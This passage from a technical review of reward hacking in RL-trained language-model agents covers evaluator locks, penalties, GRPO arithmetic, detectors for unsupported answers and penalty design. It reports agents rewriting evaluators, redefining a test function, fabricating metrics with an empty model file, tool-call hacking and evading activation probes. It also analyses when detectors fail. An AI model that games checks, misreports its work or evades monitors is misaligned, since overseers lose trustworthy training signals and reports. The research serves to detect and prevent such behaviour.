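Each lock stopped the route it was built for and had no effect on the other. A scripted attack shows what is possible, so the researchers also ran agents with an ordinary instruction to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluator in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. All of those attempts counted as successful when the evaluator was open, and none did with the clean evaluator.

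The figure of one half needs some caution. It pools equal numbers of runs from two agent designs and is the same for both language models, so one design may always have edited the evaluator and the other never. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Both language models, TinyLlama and an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen, are also far weaker than current agents. The result for the locks depends less on these details, because edits inside the workspace do not affect a clean evaluator outside it, whichever agent makes them.

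Locking made runs longer. With ordinary agents, median running times were about 25–31% longer in the settings that used a clean evaluator than in the open setting. With the control agent that changed nothing, using both locks added only about 2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and trusted checks that active agents trigger. An increase of a quarter or more could add a lot of time in reinforcement learning, which needs a very large number of rollouts, but the share would be smaller in tasks where the agent's own work takes most of the time.

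Thaman tested a wider set of four protections on the 13 models in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, first each alone and then all together. Reduced file access removes the metadata folder and makes the task files read-only. Randomised outputs change file names, or add a random value that must carry through from one step to the next. Hardened boundaries move the grader outside the sandbox, reject badly formatted submissions and protect the scoring files. Step verification checks that the agent produced its intermediate results.

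| Protection | Runs with an exploit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Task success was 83.2% without the protections and 82.8% with all of them, a difference well within chance. The agents apparently did most of the affected tasks honestly once the shortcuts were removed. No single protection removed half of the exploits. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the starting exploit rate of 6.5%, so the protections partly overlap. These figures cover all six kinds of exploit, of which tampering is one. The starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' rates in the main results, so the experiment presumably used a different mix of runs.

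Some protections would prevent far more tampering than others. Zheng and colleagues examined 419 known exploits to work out which ones each protection would have blocked. Running the evaluator in a separate environment, with only declared files passed to it, would have prevented tampering with trusted files and settings in most of the affected tasks. Making task files read-only would, on its own, have prevented it in only about a third, because agents could still alter packages or the program's environment. No form of isolation helped when the evaluator treated a crash as a pass, or when its criteria were too weak to tell a good solution from a bad one. These are estimates from past runs, and an agent trained with a protection in place might find another way around it.

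### What a penalty can add to a lock

The main reply for penalties is that a lock protects only the environment where developers install it. The agent may later work somewhere with no lock, or on a project where it needs permission to edit the tests. A penalty is meant to make the agent less inclined to tamper wherever it works.

A lock also affects what the agent learns, because tampering no longer earns a reward. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts solve a task honestly, 4 rewrite the evaluator without solving it, and 8 fail honestly. The table gives the GRPO advantages under four arrangements. The penalty in the second row is the largest from *Countdown-Code*, and the penalty in the last row subtracts 1 for any attempt to change the evaluator.

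| Arrangement | Solved honestly | Rewrote the evaluator | Failed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open evaluator, no penalty | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Open evaluator, p = 0.75 | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Locked evaluator, no penalty | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Locked evaluator, attempts penalised | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0.00 |

The lock discourages tampering more than the penalty does here, because rewriting the evaluator earns 0 under the lock and 0.25 under the penalty. The difference is greater when no rollout solves the task. Every reward is then 0 under the lock and the agent learns nothing, whereas under the penalty the rollouts that tampered have the highest reward in the group, so training reinforces them.

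But with a lock alone, an agent that tried to cheat gets the same reward as one that tried to solve the task and failed. An agent that solves the task gets full reward even if it also tried to rewrite the evaluator. Adding a penalty for attempts corrects both problems. The lock makes the penalty safer, because an agent gains nothing from an attempt the detector misses. Developers would still need to exclude accidents from the penalty, such as a formatting tool that tries to rewrite every file in the project, including the protected ones.

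The evidence that penalties change behaviour on tasks outside training is weak. The strongest is the drop in cheating on HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, where the tasks and the usual exploit both differed from those in training. But this result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, compared with a model that training had rewarded for hacking. A lock would also have removed that reward and might have reduced cheating on the other tasks just as much, which the paper doesn't test. Training directly on the true reward would have much the same effect as a lock in this game, but the paper treats it as the expensive option that a penalty is meant to avoid.

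Wu and Tang come closer to the right test in one respect. After training a model with a penalty based on its internal activations, they gave it write access to the evaluator again and measured how often it used that access. They report that the penalty suppressed hacking more robustly than altering the activations while the model was writing. However, the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems and had the same opening, so the result shows reduced hacking only in a familiar setting. The locking experiments in *RewardHackingAgents* and Thaman can't settle the matter either, because both tested models that had already been trained. Locking the evaluator did not change the models themselves, so there is no reason to expect them to behave differently than before once it is unlocked.

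To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could train one copy of a model with a locked evaluator and another with an open evaluator and a penalty, then give both copies new tasks in which they could change the tests. Until someone does this, the case for a penalty instead of a lock is weak wherever a lock is possible. The case is stronger for software work that includes editing tests, because developers can't lock the agent out of files it needs to change. Even then, they can score the result with tests the agent has never had access to.

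## Detecting final answers that the agent's own work does not support

An agent can submit a made-up answer without tampering with the evaluator or opening forbidden files. To catch this, a detector has to compare the answer with the agent's earlier work. An answer is supported if a reader who had only the task and the record of the rollout would have good reason to accept it. The record includes the files the agent read, the output of its tools and its reasoning. If the agent claims that "the model reached 85% accuracy", something in the record other than the claim itself has to support it.

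An agent's work can fail to support a correct answer or can support a wrong one. Suppose an agent has to find out which part of a computer system caused an outage, and the cause was the database.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent finds the database error in the logs and answers "database" | The agent reads nothing and guesses "database" because databases often fail |
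| Wrong | A faulty clock has put the log entries in the wrong order, and they point to the network | The agent reads nothing and guesses "network" |

A scorer that checks only the final answer gives both rollouts in the top row a reward of 1, because both agents submitted the same word. If 16 rollouts are split equally among the four cases, GRPO gives the eight correct ones an advantage of +1 and the other eight −1. Training then reinforces lucky guesses as much as correct answers reached by investigation. It also discourages the behavior in the four rollouts where the agent investigated carefully but had misleading evidence.

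Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-G1* that, for agents that search for information, a reward for correctness gives equal credit to a correct answer based on retrieved documents, one from memory, and one from memory after a pointless search.

Successful runs often contain faulty work. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs of research agents for *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, and experts marked the parts of each run where an error affected the path to the answer. Of the successful runs, 36.9% contained at least one such error. These errors include misread requirements and faulty calculations as well as unsupported claims, so the share of correct answers without support is probably lower.

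### The invented metrics

In the run from Thaman's benchmark where DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up its results, the agent had to prepare a dataset, choose features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. The checker in the sandbox tested only the format of the submission. It required a file containing the model and a report of the model's precision, recall and F1, which measure how well it classifies.

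The made-up figures were plausible given how common each class was in the data, and they passed every check together with an empty model file. In its reasoning, the agent described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

Thaman also gives a reconstruction of this pattern with specific numbers. The agent does the preprocessing, skips the training, and reports a precision of 0.847, a recall of 0.812 and an F1 of 0.829. F1 depends entirely on the other two:

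F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented figures satisfy this formula, so a checker that also tested whether the numbers were consistent would still have passed them. The evidence against them is elsewhere in the rollout, where the agent ran no training command, no tool output contains the three numbers, and the model file is empty.

### Required files and recomputation

The simplest test of support lists the files the work must produce and flags a rollout that lacks them. Thaman's rules flag an agent that produces a later file without the earlier ones it depends on. An empty file passes this test if the detector checks only that the file exists.

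The detector can instead load the model, run it on test data and compare the results with the report. Thaman's grader recomputed the results on hidden data and exposed the invented figures. In tasks with dependent steps, it also checks the links between them. In the log-forensics tasks, the agent finds a time window, lists identifiers from that window, and matches each identifier to a record. The grader checks that the identifiers fall inside the window and that each has the right record. It rejects a file that has the right format but doesn't match the recomputed result.

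The grader has to recompute from the original inputs. If it only compared the agent's files with each other, an agent could guess an answer and write intermediate files to fit it. Thaman's step-verification setting can also require the agent to run a specified command or include a token it could not forge. But requiring a particular command would also flag an honest agent that got the same result with its own program.

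These checks matter most when the agent can't test its own work. Thaman found that exploit rates rose sharply in chains of five steps, which are the first to include a step graded on data or criteria hidden from the agent. Recomputation is also easiest in such tasks, because they have a definite result to reproduce. It doesn't help when an agent answers a question by reading web pages, because the agent can honestly reach the same conclusion through different searches.

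### Checking that the agent retrieved the evidence

For questions like these, a detector can compare the answer with the log of what the agent retrieved. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this with fixed rules and no LLM judge. Each task has a contract that lists the places the agent must check, the evidence it may use, and any limits on dates or access. Software drafts the contract by observing a run, and a person corrects it. A program then checks the agent's searches, the documents it opened, and its citations against the contract, so the same log always receives the same score.

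In one example set in a simulated company, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether anyone had created an internal wiki page involving a certain employee that day. It answered that there was no such page, and cited a meeting and another wiki page. It had never opened the page that would have proved it wrong. The answer, weighted at 30%, scored 0, and the evidence path, weighted at 70%, scored 0.273, for a combined score of 0.191.

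Flynt gave the question and the agent's response to two language models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the response 0.90, and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity on that date, but the agent hadn't done so.

This comparison is limited evidence against LLM judges because neither model had the log or the right answer. It shows only that a judge can't tell from the response alone whether the agent's work supports its answer. The agent's answer was also wrong, so an ordinary correctness check would have caught it.

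Flynt's overall results better illustrate the problem of correct answers without support. On 39 questions about whether some expected event had happened, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer score averaged 0.487 without tools and 0.359 when it could search. A reward based only on these answers would have been higher for guessing than for investigating.

*GroundEval* also penalises agents for using evidence that the task forbids. If the question is what an employee could have known on March 5, an agent may not rely on a report from March 12, even if the report leads to the right answer. The record supports such an answer, but the agent broke the task's rules to reach it, so developers should score this fault separately from missing support.

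The method depends on the quality of the log and the contract. Evidence that developers put directly into the prompt doesn't appear in the log of tool calls, and a logged call that opens the right document doesn't prove that the agent used it. If the observed run never visited some relevant place, the draft contract will omit it unless the reviewer notices. Flynt used the system to evaluate agents. Training would require contracts for many more tasks, although developers can reuse each contract across models.

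### Changing the evidence

Researchers can test whether an answer depended on the evidence by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. Cheng and colleagues stop a search agent just before it answers, delete the text it retrieved, and keep the question, searches and reasoning. The model then answers again, and if the new answer differs from the original, they count the original as relying on the evidence.

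In one of their checks, with a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of everyday factual questions, deleting the evidence changed 72% of the answers. Some of the other 28% might still have depended on the evidence, because the agent could have copied the relevant fact into its reasoning before the deletion. When the researchers also removed the reasoning, the share of changed answers rose only to 75%.

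In another test, they replaced the right answer in the retrieved documents with a false one. An untrained version of the same model kept its original answer in only 7% of the cases it had first answered correctly. The figures from the two tests come from different sets of runs, and the tests also measure different things. A model can answer from memory when the evidence is removed, but it mostly follows false evidence when given it. Neither test measures the share of answers that lack support.

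Both tests measure whether the answer depends on the record, which is a stricter requirement than whether the record supports it. Suppose an agent already knows the capital of a country, looks it up anyway and finds a page that confirms it. Deleting the page won't change the answer, even though the page supports it. Penalizing every unchanged answer would punish the agent for checking something it already knew.

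Longer runs have more places where evidence can matter. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten documents from a single search and replays the rest of the run to isolate that document's effect. Repeating this for every document and every search takes a lot of computation, and an agent may also find the same fact elsewhere. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark where agents trace faults in data systems, hid decisive evidence at the moment an agent reached it, and only a modest share of the diagnoses changed. The agents may have had enough other evidence to reach the same diagnosis. The researchers did not repeat the runs with nothing hidden, so they can't say how many answers would have changed by chance.

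The result can depend on what is hidden. In *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025), an agent used a tool to pick out relevant regions of an image. Hiding the region the tool had selected did not affect the tool's score, because the tool selected another. But in 77 cases where the agent had acted on a region, hiding that region made the agent's predictions worse.

### Proof-of-Use

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, built tests of this kind into the training reward to stop what they call tool-call hacking, where an agent earns its reward with correctly formatted tool calls and right answers while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. When they retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads the pages. In another test, they replaced the contents of a tool's results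 with the word "content", and DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found useful information.

Their own agent is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It first learns the required format from examples written by GPT-5 and then trains with GRPO on questions that need facts from several sources. Its reward is the average of a citation reward, a perturbation reward and an answer reward. A rollout with invalid formatting gets −1 instead.

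The citation reward requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the results were helpful. If it says yes, it must cite at least one retrieved item by its identifier, and if it says no, it must cite none. A step gets +1 if it follows these rules and every cited identifier exists, and −1 otherwise. An agent can still get +1 by citing an irrelevant item, because the reward doesn't depend on what the item contains.

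The perturbation reward depends on the contents of the cited text. The researchers pick one correctly cited step and measure the probability q that the model calls the results helpful. If the agent had called them helpful, they replace the cited text with unrelated text and measure the new probability, q′, and the reward is q − q′. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, while a fall to 0.88 gives 0.02. If the agent had called them unhelpful, they insert a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the reward is q′ − q.

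This rewards the agent for noticing whether a passage is relevant. It doesn't test whether the final answer depends on the passages, so an agent could judge every passage well and still answer from memory.

The answer reward covers part of that gap. An LLM judge gives a support score from 0 to 1 for how well the cited evidence backs the final answer. The score is 0 if the agent cites nothing validly or answers without using a tool. The researchers combine it with a correctness score:

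answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

The weight α is high while the agent's average correctness is low, and falls as the agent improves. Without the support score, training was unstable and often collapsed. Perturbing two steps per rollout instead of one gave steadier training and better final performance.

The table compares the trained agent with the best competing result on each set of questions. The first two columns give the percentage of answers an LLM judge accepted, and the next two give the word overlap with the reference answer.

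| Questions | *Proof-of-Use*, judged | Best other, judged | *Proof-of-Use*, overlap | Best other, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 78.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 67.2 | 61.9 | 45.5 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 85.0 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| MuSiQue | 34.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 27.1 |
| Bamboogle | 74.6 | 72.8 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| PopQA | 61.2 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 51.1 |

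The agent leads on all seven sets according to the LLM judge, but on only four by word overlap. Training also rewarded answers that an LLM judge accepted, so word overlap is the more independent measure. The agent was also less distracted by an irrelevant tool than DeepResearcher was. When the researchers added one to a set of biomedical questions, the agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

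These are mostly measures of accuracy and don't establish how often an answer lacked support before and after training. More direct evidence comes from the test with the word "content", where the trained agent recognised that the result was useless and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues report that this happened consistently, but give only one example and no rate.

*Proof-of-Use* rewards support, whereas a detector-scored penalty would subtract reward when support is missing. Under GRPO the two can have the same effect. If s is the support score, adding λs to every reward gives the same advantages as subtracting λ(1 − s), because the resulting rewards differ by a constant, which GRPO removes when it compares rewards within a group. Which rollouts get a low support score matters more. *Proof-of-Use* gives a support score of 0 both to an agent that correctly answers from memory and to one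 whose cited evidence has nothing to do with its answer.

The pressure against unsupported answers weakens as the agent gets better at producing correct ones, because α falls. A wrong answer with full support earns an answer reward of α, and a correct answer with no support earns 1 − α. The supported wrong answer therefore earns more early in training, when α is above one half, but the unsupported correct answer earns more once α drops below one half. The citation and perturbation rewards keep their weight, but neither checks the final answer.

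### Why missing support is the hardest of the three to detect

Whether a final answer is supported depends on the whole rollout, so a detector has to identify what the answer relies on, find the evidence for each part and judge whether it is enough. An unsupported guess early in the run may be harmless if the agent checks it later, or it may be the only basis for the answer. A detector for leaked answers or evaluator changes can instead look for an event, such as the agent opening an answer key or editing a test.

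Honest agents also skip steps they don't need. Before training, Cheng and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model could answer 14% of the everyday factual questions without searching. More capable models know more, so a rule requiring a retrieved source for every answer would produce more false positives as agents improve. It would also teach them to search needlessly.

Cheng and colleagues therefore give a bonus to correct answers from memory when an activation probe predicts that the model knows the answer. For correct answers after a search, the bonus depends on how much the model needed to search and how much its answer relied on the results. Probes predict both quantities, because deleting the evidence instead would require generating up to one extra answer per rollout. The trained agent matched 45% of the reference answers exactly and made 2.1 searches per question. On the same questions,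 an agent rewarded for correctness, with a fixed bonus for answering directly, matched 35% exactly and made 3.3 searches per question.

A rollout can contain all the expected steps even if the answer didn't come from them. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent rewarded for tool use as well as accuracy used its tools more, but often answered before using them. A detector that only counted tool calls would have missed this, but one that checked whether the calls came before the answer could have caught it. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) reports a test in which an agent was rewarded for calls that fitted its goal, regardless of what information they returned. Late in training, the reward for the calls rose while the reward for answers collapsed.

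Fixed rules can't cover all these cases, so developers often use an LLM judge, which also makes errors. Wang and colleagues gave four language models complete research runs, divided into stretches of work, and asked which stretches contained errors that affected the answer. The models found only 22–34% of these stretches in the easier runs and 11–23% in the harder ones. On average, 30–53% of the stretches they flagged contained such errors. The models could mistake ordinary exploration for an error, focus too much on the final answer, or miss an early claim that later work relied on.

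Wang and colleagues got better results by dividing the job into steps. Their system lists the agent's claims, labels the support for each as direct, weak, missing or conflicting, and traces which later steps rely on each claim. It found 58–67% of the errors in the easier runs and 31–41% in the harder ones, and 57–69% of its flags were correct. All 1,000 test runs contained an error, so these figures don't measure how often the system would flag an error-free run, and that false-positive rate matters a lot when flags lead to penalties.

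A judge that knows the right answer may also overlook that the agent never established it, and a persuasive explanation for poor work can mislead a judge. Still, an imperfect judge can be useful in training. Cheng and colleagues trained a comparison agent using GPT-5's scores for how well the evidence supported its answers. When people assessed answers to 600 questions, they found that 35.5% of that agent's answers were both correct and supported, compared with 36.0% for the agent trained with probes. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

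## Turning a detector's score into a training penalty

After a detector scores a rollout, developers must decide how much to reduce its reward. They choose a form, which is the rule that turns the score into a penalty, and a penalty weight λ. Hacking still raises the agent's total reward if λ is too small, but a λ that is too large can make the penalty outweigh the reward for solving the task.

### Five forms of penalty

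In this table, R and ψ are again the task reward and the detector's score, τ is the threshold for flagging a rollout, and c is the score below which no penalty applies.

| Form | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Flat | R − λ if ψ ≥ τ, otherwise R |
| Proportional | R − λψ |
| Above a floor | R − λ × max(0, ψ − c) |
| Standardised within the group | R − λ × max(0, z), where z = (ψ − group mean) / group standard deviation |
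| Screening | R if ψ < τ, otherwise no update from this rollout |

A flat penalty is the same size whether a score barely crosses the threshold or is close to 1, so the agent gains only by getting its score below the threshold. A proportional penalty reduces the reward for every rollout, including honest ones with low scores, and the agent gains from any reduction in its score, however small.

A floor removes the penalty on honest rollouts with low scores. With c = 0.5 and λ = 10, an honest rollout that scores 0.2 gets no penalty, whereas a proportional penalty would be 2. But the floor also lowers the penalty on a hack that scores 0.9 from 9 to 4, so developers would have to raise λ to keep the penalty on hacks as strong.

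Some penalties mix these forms. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, penalise a model that answers medical questions without reasoning first. Their detector measures how closely the model's reasoning text resembles stock phrases such as "the answer is definitely". The penalty is zero below a threshold and proportional to the whole score above it. If the threshold were 0.5, a score of 0.49 would receive no penalty and a score of 0.51 would receive a penalty of 0.51 times the weight. With a floor at 0.5, only the excess over 0.5 would count, so the penalty for a score of 0.51 would be 0.01 times the weight.

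Standardising compares each score with the others in the same GRPO group and penalises only those above average. The penalty then doesn't depend on the overall level or spread of the detector's scores, but at least one rollout is penalised whenever the scores differ. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are honest, seven score 0.02 and one scores 0.04. The last has a z-score of 2.65, so with λ = 10 its penalty is 26.5, even though the detector gave it a very low score.

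Screening drops flagged rollouts rather than subtracting a penalty from their rewards. In Wong and colleagues' version, a flagged rollout doesn't count towards the group's mean or standard deviation, and the agent learns nothing from that rollout's reward. When the detector flags many rollouts, the agent has fewer left to learn from.

### The weight at which hacking stops paying

Suppose a hack always earns a task reward of 1, while honest work earns 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. The penalty is flat, and TPR and FPR are the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. The average rewards are then:

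hacking: 1 − λ × TPR

honest work: s − λ × FPR

Honest work pays better when s − λ × FPR is greater than 1 − λ × TPR. Rearranging gives the break-even weight:

λ > (1 − s) / (TPR − FPR)

If honest work succeeds 35% of the time and the detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, λ must exceed 0.65 / 0.85, or about 0.76. If the agent changes its hacks so that recall falls to 0.30, λ must exceed 0.65 / 0.25 = 2.6. A penalty with λ = 1 would therefore discourage hacking at first but not after recall fell that far. With the same success rate and false-positive rate, raising λ to 2 keeps hacking unprofitable until recall drops below about 0.38.

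For a proportional penalty, the same formula holds if the average score on hacks replaces the true-positive rate and the average score on honest rollouts replaces the false-positive rate.

The difference between the two rates also appears in research on unreliable verifiers, the programs that decide whether an answer is correct. A true positive there is a correct answer that the verifier accepts. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), incorrect ways of answering die out during training if the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate, and take over if it is lower. While the difference is positive, the verifier's errors mainly slow learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that the false-positive rate is a constant that cancels when the group's average is subtracted, so the remaining learning signal is proportional to the difference.

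A verifier slightly better than chance can eventually teach the right behaviour, but a penalty has to meet a stricter condition because the task reward also reinforces hacking. In the example, a detector whose true-positive and false-positive rates differ by only 0.05 would need λ above 13, and at that weight its false positives would heavily penalize honest agents.

The formula uses an average success rate, but GRPO compares rollouts on a single problem. On a problem the agent never solves honestly, s is 0 and the break-even weight rises from 0.76 to 1.18, so a weight of 1 would discourage hacking on problems of average difficulty but encourage it on the hardest ones.

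### What the agent learns from one group

Suppose a GRPO group contains eight rollouts: four hacks that the detector flags, one hack that it misses, one honest pass and two honest failures. Every hack and the honest pass earn a task reward of 1. The table gives the resulting advantages.

| Arrangement | Flagged hacks | Unflagged hack | Honest pass | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
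| Flat penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.00 | +1.41 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| Flat penalty, λ = 1.5 | −0.82 | +1.63 | +1.63 | 0.00 |
| Flat penalty, λ = 10 | −1.00 | +1.10 | +1.10 | +0.89 |
| Screening | No update | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

At λ = 0.5, a flagged hack still has a reward of 0.5, which is higher than the reward for an honest failure. Training therefore discourages honest failures but not flagged hacks. At λ = 1.5, a flagged hack has a reward of −0.5, the lowest of any outcome.

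The unflagged hack and the honest pass both have a reward of 1, so they get the same advantage at every penalty weight. Raising λ from 0 to 1.5 nearly triples that advantage. A stronger penalty therefore reinforces both honest solutions and undetected hacks more strongly, and the agent will tend to learn whichever it produces more often.

At λ = 10, an honest failure has an advantage of +0.89, nearly as high as the +1.10 for an honest pass. The penalties account for almost all the variation in reward, so the agent learns to avoid flags but learns little about solving the problem.

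If all eight rollouts are flagged as hacks and have equal task rewards, a flat penalty lowers every reward by the same amount. Every advantage is then zero, so the agent learns nothing from them, however large λ is. This can happen once the agent usually hacks, so a flat penalty works best if it starts before then.

A proportional penalty does produce a signal in that group, but it gives the highest advantage to the hack with the lowest score, because the rollouts differ only in their scores. If seven hacks score 0.95 and one scores 0.85, the last gets an advantage of +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the penalty's weight, so even a tiny proportional penalty trains the agent to hack in ways that score lower.

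### Combining several detectors

An agent that can copy leaked answers, modify the evaluator and submit unsupported answers needs a detector for each. The simplest way to combine them is to add their penalties:

training reward = R − (λ₁ψ₁ + λ₂ψ₂ + λ₃ψ₃)

Here ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃ are the scores for leakage, evaluator modification and missing support, and each has its own weight. Bin Tarek and Beheshti use a weighted sum of this kind with two penalties.

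Adding up penalties from several detectors can punish one act twice. An agent that copies its answer from the grader's index triggers the leakage detector, and it may also trigger the detector for unsupported answers because it did none of the analysis. If the task reward is 1 and each flag subtracts 1.5, copying that triggers both detectors earns −2, while rewriting the evaluator and triggering one detector earns −0.5. Training would then discourage copying much more strongly than rewriting the evaluator, even though nobody had decided that copying was worse.

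Bin Tarek and Beheshti's reward has such an overlap. The model must put its reasoning inside a marked section. A wrong answer in the correct format gets a task reward of 0, but a wrong answer with misplaced reasoning gets −1. A separate penalty applies if the model writes too much before the marked section, so a model that does this and answers wrongly is penalized twice for the same formatting fault.

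Developers can limit the total with a cap:

training reward = R − min(C, λ₁ψ₁ + λ₂ψ₂ + λ₃ψ₃)

With a cap of C = 1.5, both exploits in the example receive a penalty of 1.5. A cap also limits the penalty when several detectors wrongly flag the same honest rollout. However, once an agent's first exploit reaches the cap, a second adds no further penalty. Developers may want to penalize both if they are separate acts, such as copying an answer and editing the tests. They can group the flags by the event that caused them, apply one penalty per event, and set the cap high enough for two.

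Adding detectors also increases the number of honest rollouts that are penalised. If three detectors each have a false-positive rate of 5% and make their errors independently, at least one of them will flag 14% of honest rollouts. If the penalties are summed, the two extra detectors don't change the break-even weight for an exploit that only the third can detect, because they flag that exploit as often as they flag honest work. If a rollout instead receives a single flat penalty for any number of flags, the break-even weight in the earlier example rises from 0.76 to 0.85.

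### Varying the form, weight and recall

Wong and colleagues tested many of these choices on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in a coding environment where it learned to hack without being prompted to. The model writes solutions to medium and hard LeetCode problems, and the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests will evaluate them. If the model defines its own run_tests, that version replaces the real one, and the solution passes even if the function does nothing.

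Passing the tests earns a reward of 3.0, and writing code that compiles earns 0.5. Each training run lasts 400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. The researchers repeated every setup with ten random seeds, which change the order of the training problems, among other things. They counted a run as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct solutions, or if the model's success rate fell below half of what it was before training.

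All the runs without a detector learned to hack. Most runs with a flat penalty did too, whether the detector was an activation probe or an LLM judge. The flat penalty was 3.0, equal to the reward for passing, so λ is 1 in the break-even formula.

The researchers also simulated detectors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random, which leaves no pattern for the model to exploit. For a detector with 90% accuracy, they estimate the average reward as follows, using the 35% success rate of honest attempts at the time hacking usually took off:

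hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work gets a higher reward, as expected from the formula, which gives a break-even weight of 0.65 / 0.8 = 0.81. By the same calculation, with a detector that is 70% accurate, hacking gets a higher reward than honest work, 1.4 compared with 0.65. Wong and colleagues report that performance after training against the simulated detectors was in line with the expected value of hacking.

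By the same calculation, the real detectors seem to have started at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the probe's thresholds on a separate dataset, aiming for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but the rates on coding rollouts were quite different. The last column shows the formula's result for s = 0.35.

| Detector | Recall on coding rollouts | False-positive rate | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
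| Probe, 1% target | 0.13 | 0.008 | 5.3 |
| Probe, 5% target | 0.51 | 0.096 | 1.6 |
| Probe, 10% target | 0.88 | 0.397 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 0.67 | 0.035 | 1.0 |

At a weight of 1, the standard probe penalty was too small to offset the reward from hacking, even before the model learned to evade the probe. The judge's penalty roughly offset it. The judge classified 86% of the validation examples correctly but missed a third of the hacks. Both detectors got worse during training as the model learned to evade them, so these figures explain only part of the failure.

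Wong and colleagues then compared proportional penalties, flat penalties and screening. They set the penalty's weight to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for passing, and raised the detector's recall by lowering its threshold. Penalties with low weight or low recall did not suppress hacking, and the model learned the exploit without needing to evade the detector first. Higher weights and higher recall suppressed hacking more often.

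To compare the arrangements on one scale, the researchers divided the average penalty by the average task reward over the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher ratio tended to have less hacking (a correlation of −0.65). They also tended to have more evasion of the probes, though this association was weaker (a correlation of −0.24 with a measure that falls as evasion increases). The model had not yet started hacking in the first 20 steps, so the ratio mostly reflects false positives and the scores of honest code. A perfect detector would have a ratio near zero and could still work well, so the ratio is a poor target to optimise.

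The strongest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight, caused 40% of runs to collapse. The model stopped solving problems and wrote trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged. The average penalty at the start of these runs was close to the full reward for passing, which implies an average probe score near 0.5 for ordinary code.

GRPO's comparison of attempts within a group explains how this leads to collapse. At double weight, the penalty is 6 times the detector's score. A program that compiles but fails gets 0.5 before the penalty. If it is an honest attempt with a detector score of 0.5, its reward is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. If it is a trivial program with a score of 0.03, its reward is about 0.3. On a problem where no attempt succeeds, the trivial program therefore gets the highest advantage in the group. Once such programs are common, honest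 successes are too rare to compete with them. The detector then flags nothing, and the hacking rate is zero.

Screening avoids this problem because it never makes a reward negative. With probes, it also prevented the model from changing its activations to lower the score, but the model still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening did not help with judges.

Screening failed in 4 of 10 runs even when the researchers used the true labels to drop every successful hack, meaning a rollout that passed its own tests but failed the real ones. Some rollouts replaced the test function and also solved the problem. These did not count as successful hacks, so they stayed in training with full reward and taught the model to replace the function. A penalty on successful hacks would have given the model some reason not to do this, but dropping them gave it none.

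Wong and colleagues suggest combining screening with a threshold low enough to catch attempted hacks too. They tested this in an environment that rewards a model for medical advice but gives partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A simple probe penalty had no effect. With a lower threshold, easier problems and screening, the hacking rate fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance dropped by 1.2 points. The detector flagged 48% of honest answers on the validation data. That rate would be very damaging with a large penalty but apparently did little harm with screening.

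The approach worked poorly in a third environment, where the model added invented facts to biographies. The same changes to the probe reduced hacking by only 9 points, and removing either screening or the easier problems slightly improved the result. A stronger judge with a lower threshold reduced hacking by 86 points there.

Easier problems also reduced hacking without any detector. Raising the starting success rate in the coding environment from 20% to 49% lowered the share of runs that hacked from 100% to 60%. A higher success rate lowers the break-even weight and reduces how much the agent learns from its first hacks. In a group of 16 with one hack, the hack's advantage is +1.73 when there are three honest passes and +0.88 when there are eight.

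### The cost to honest code

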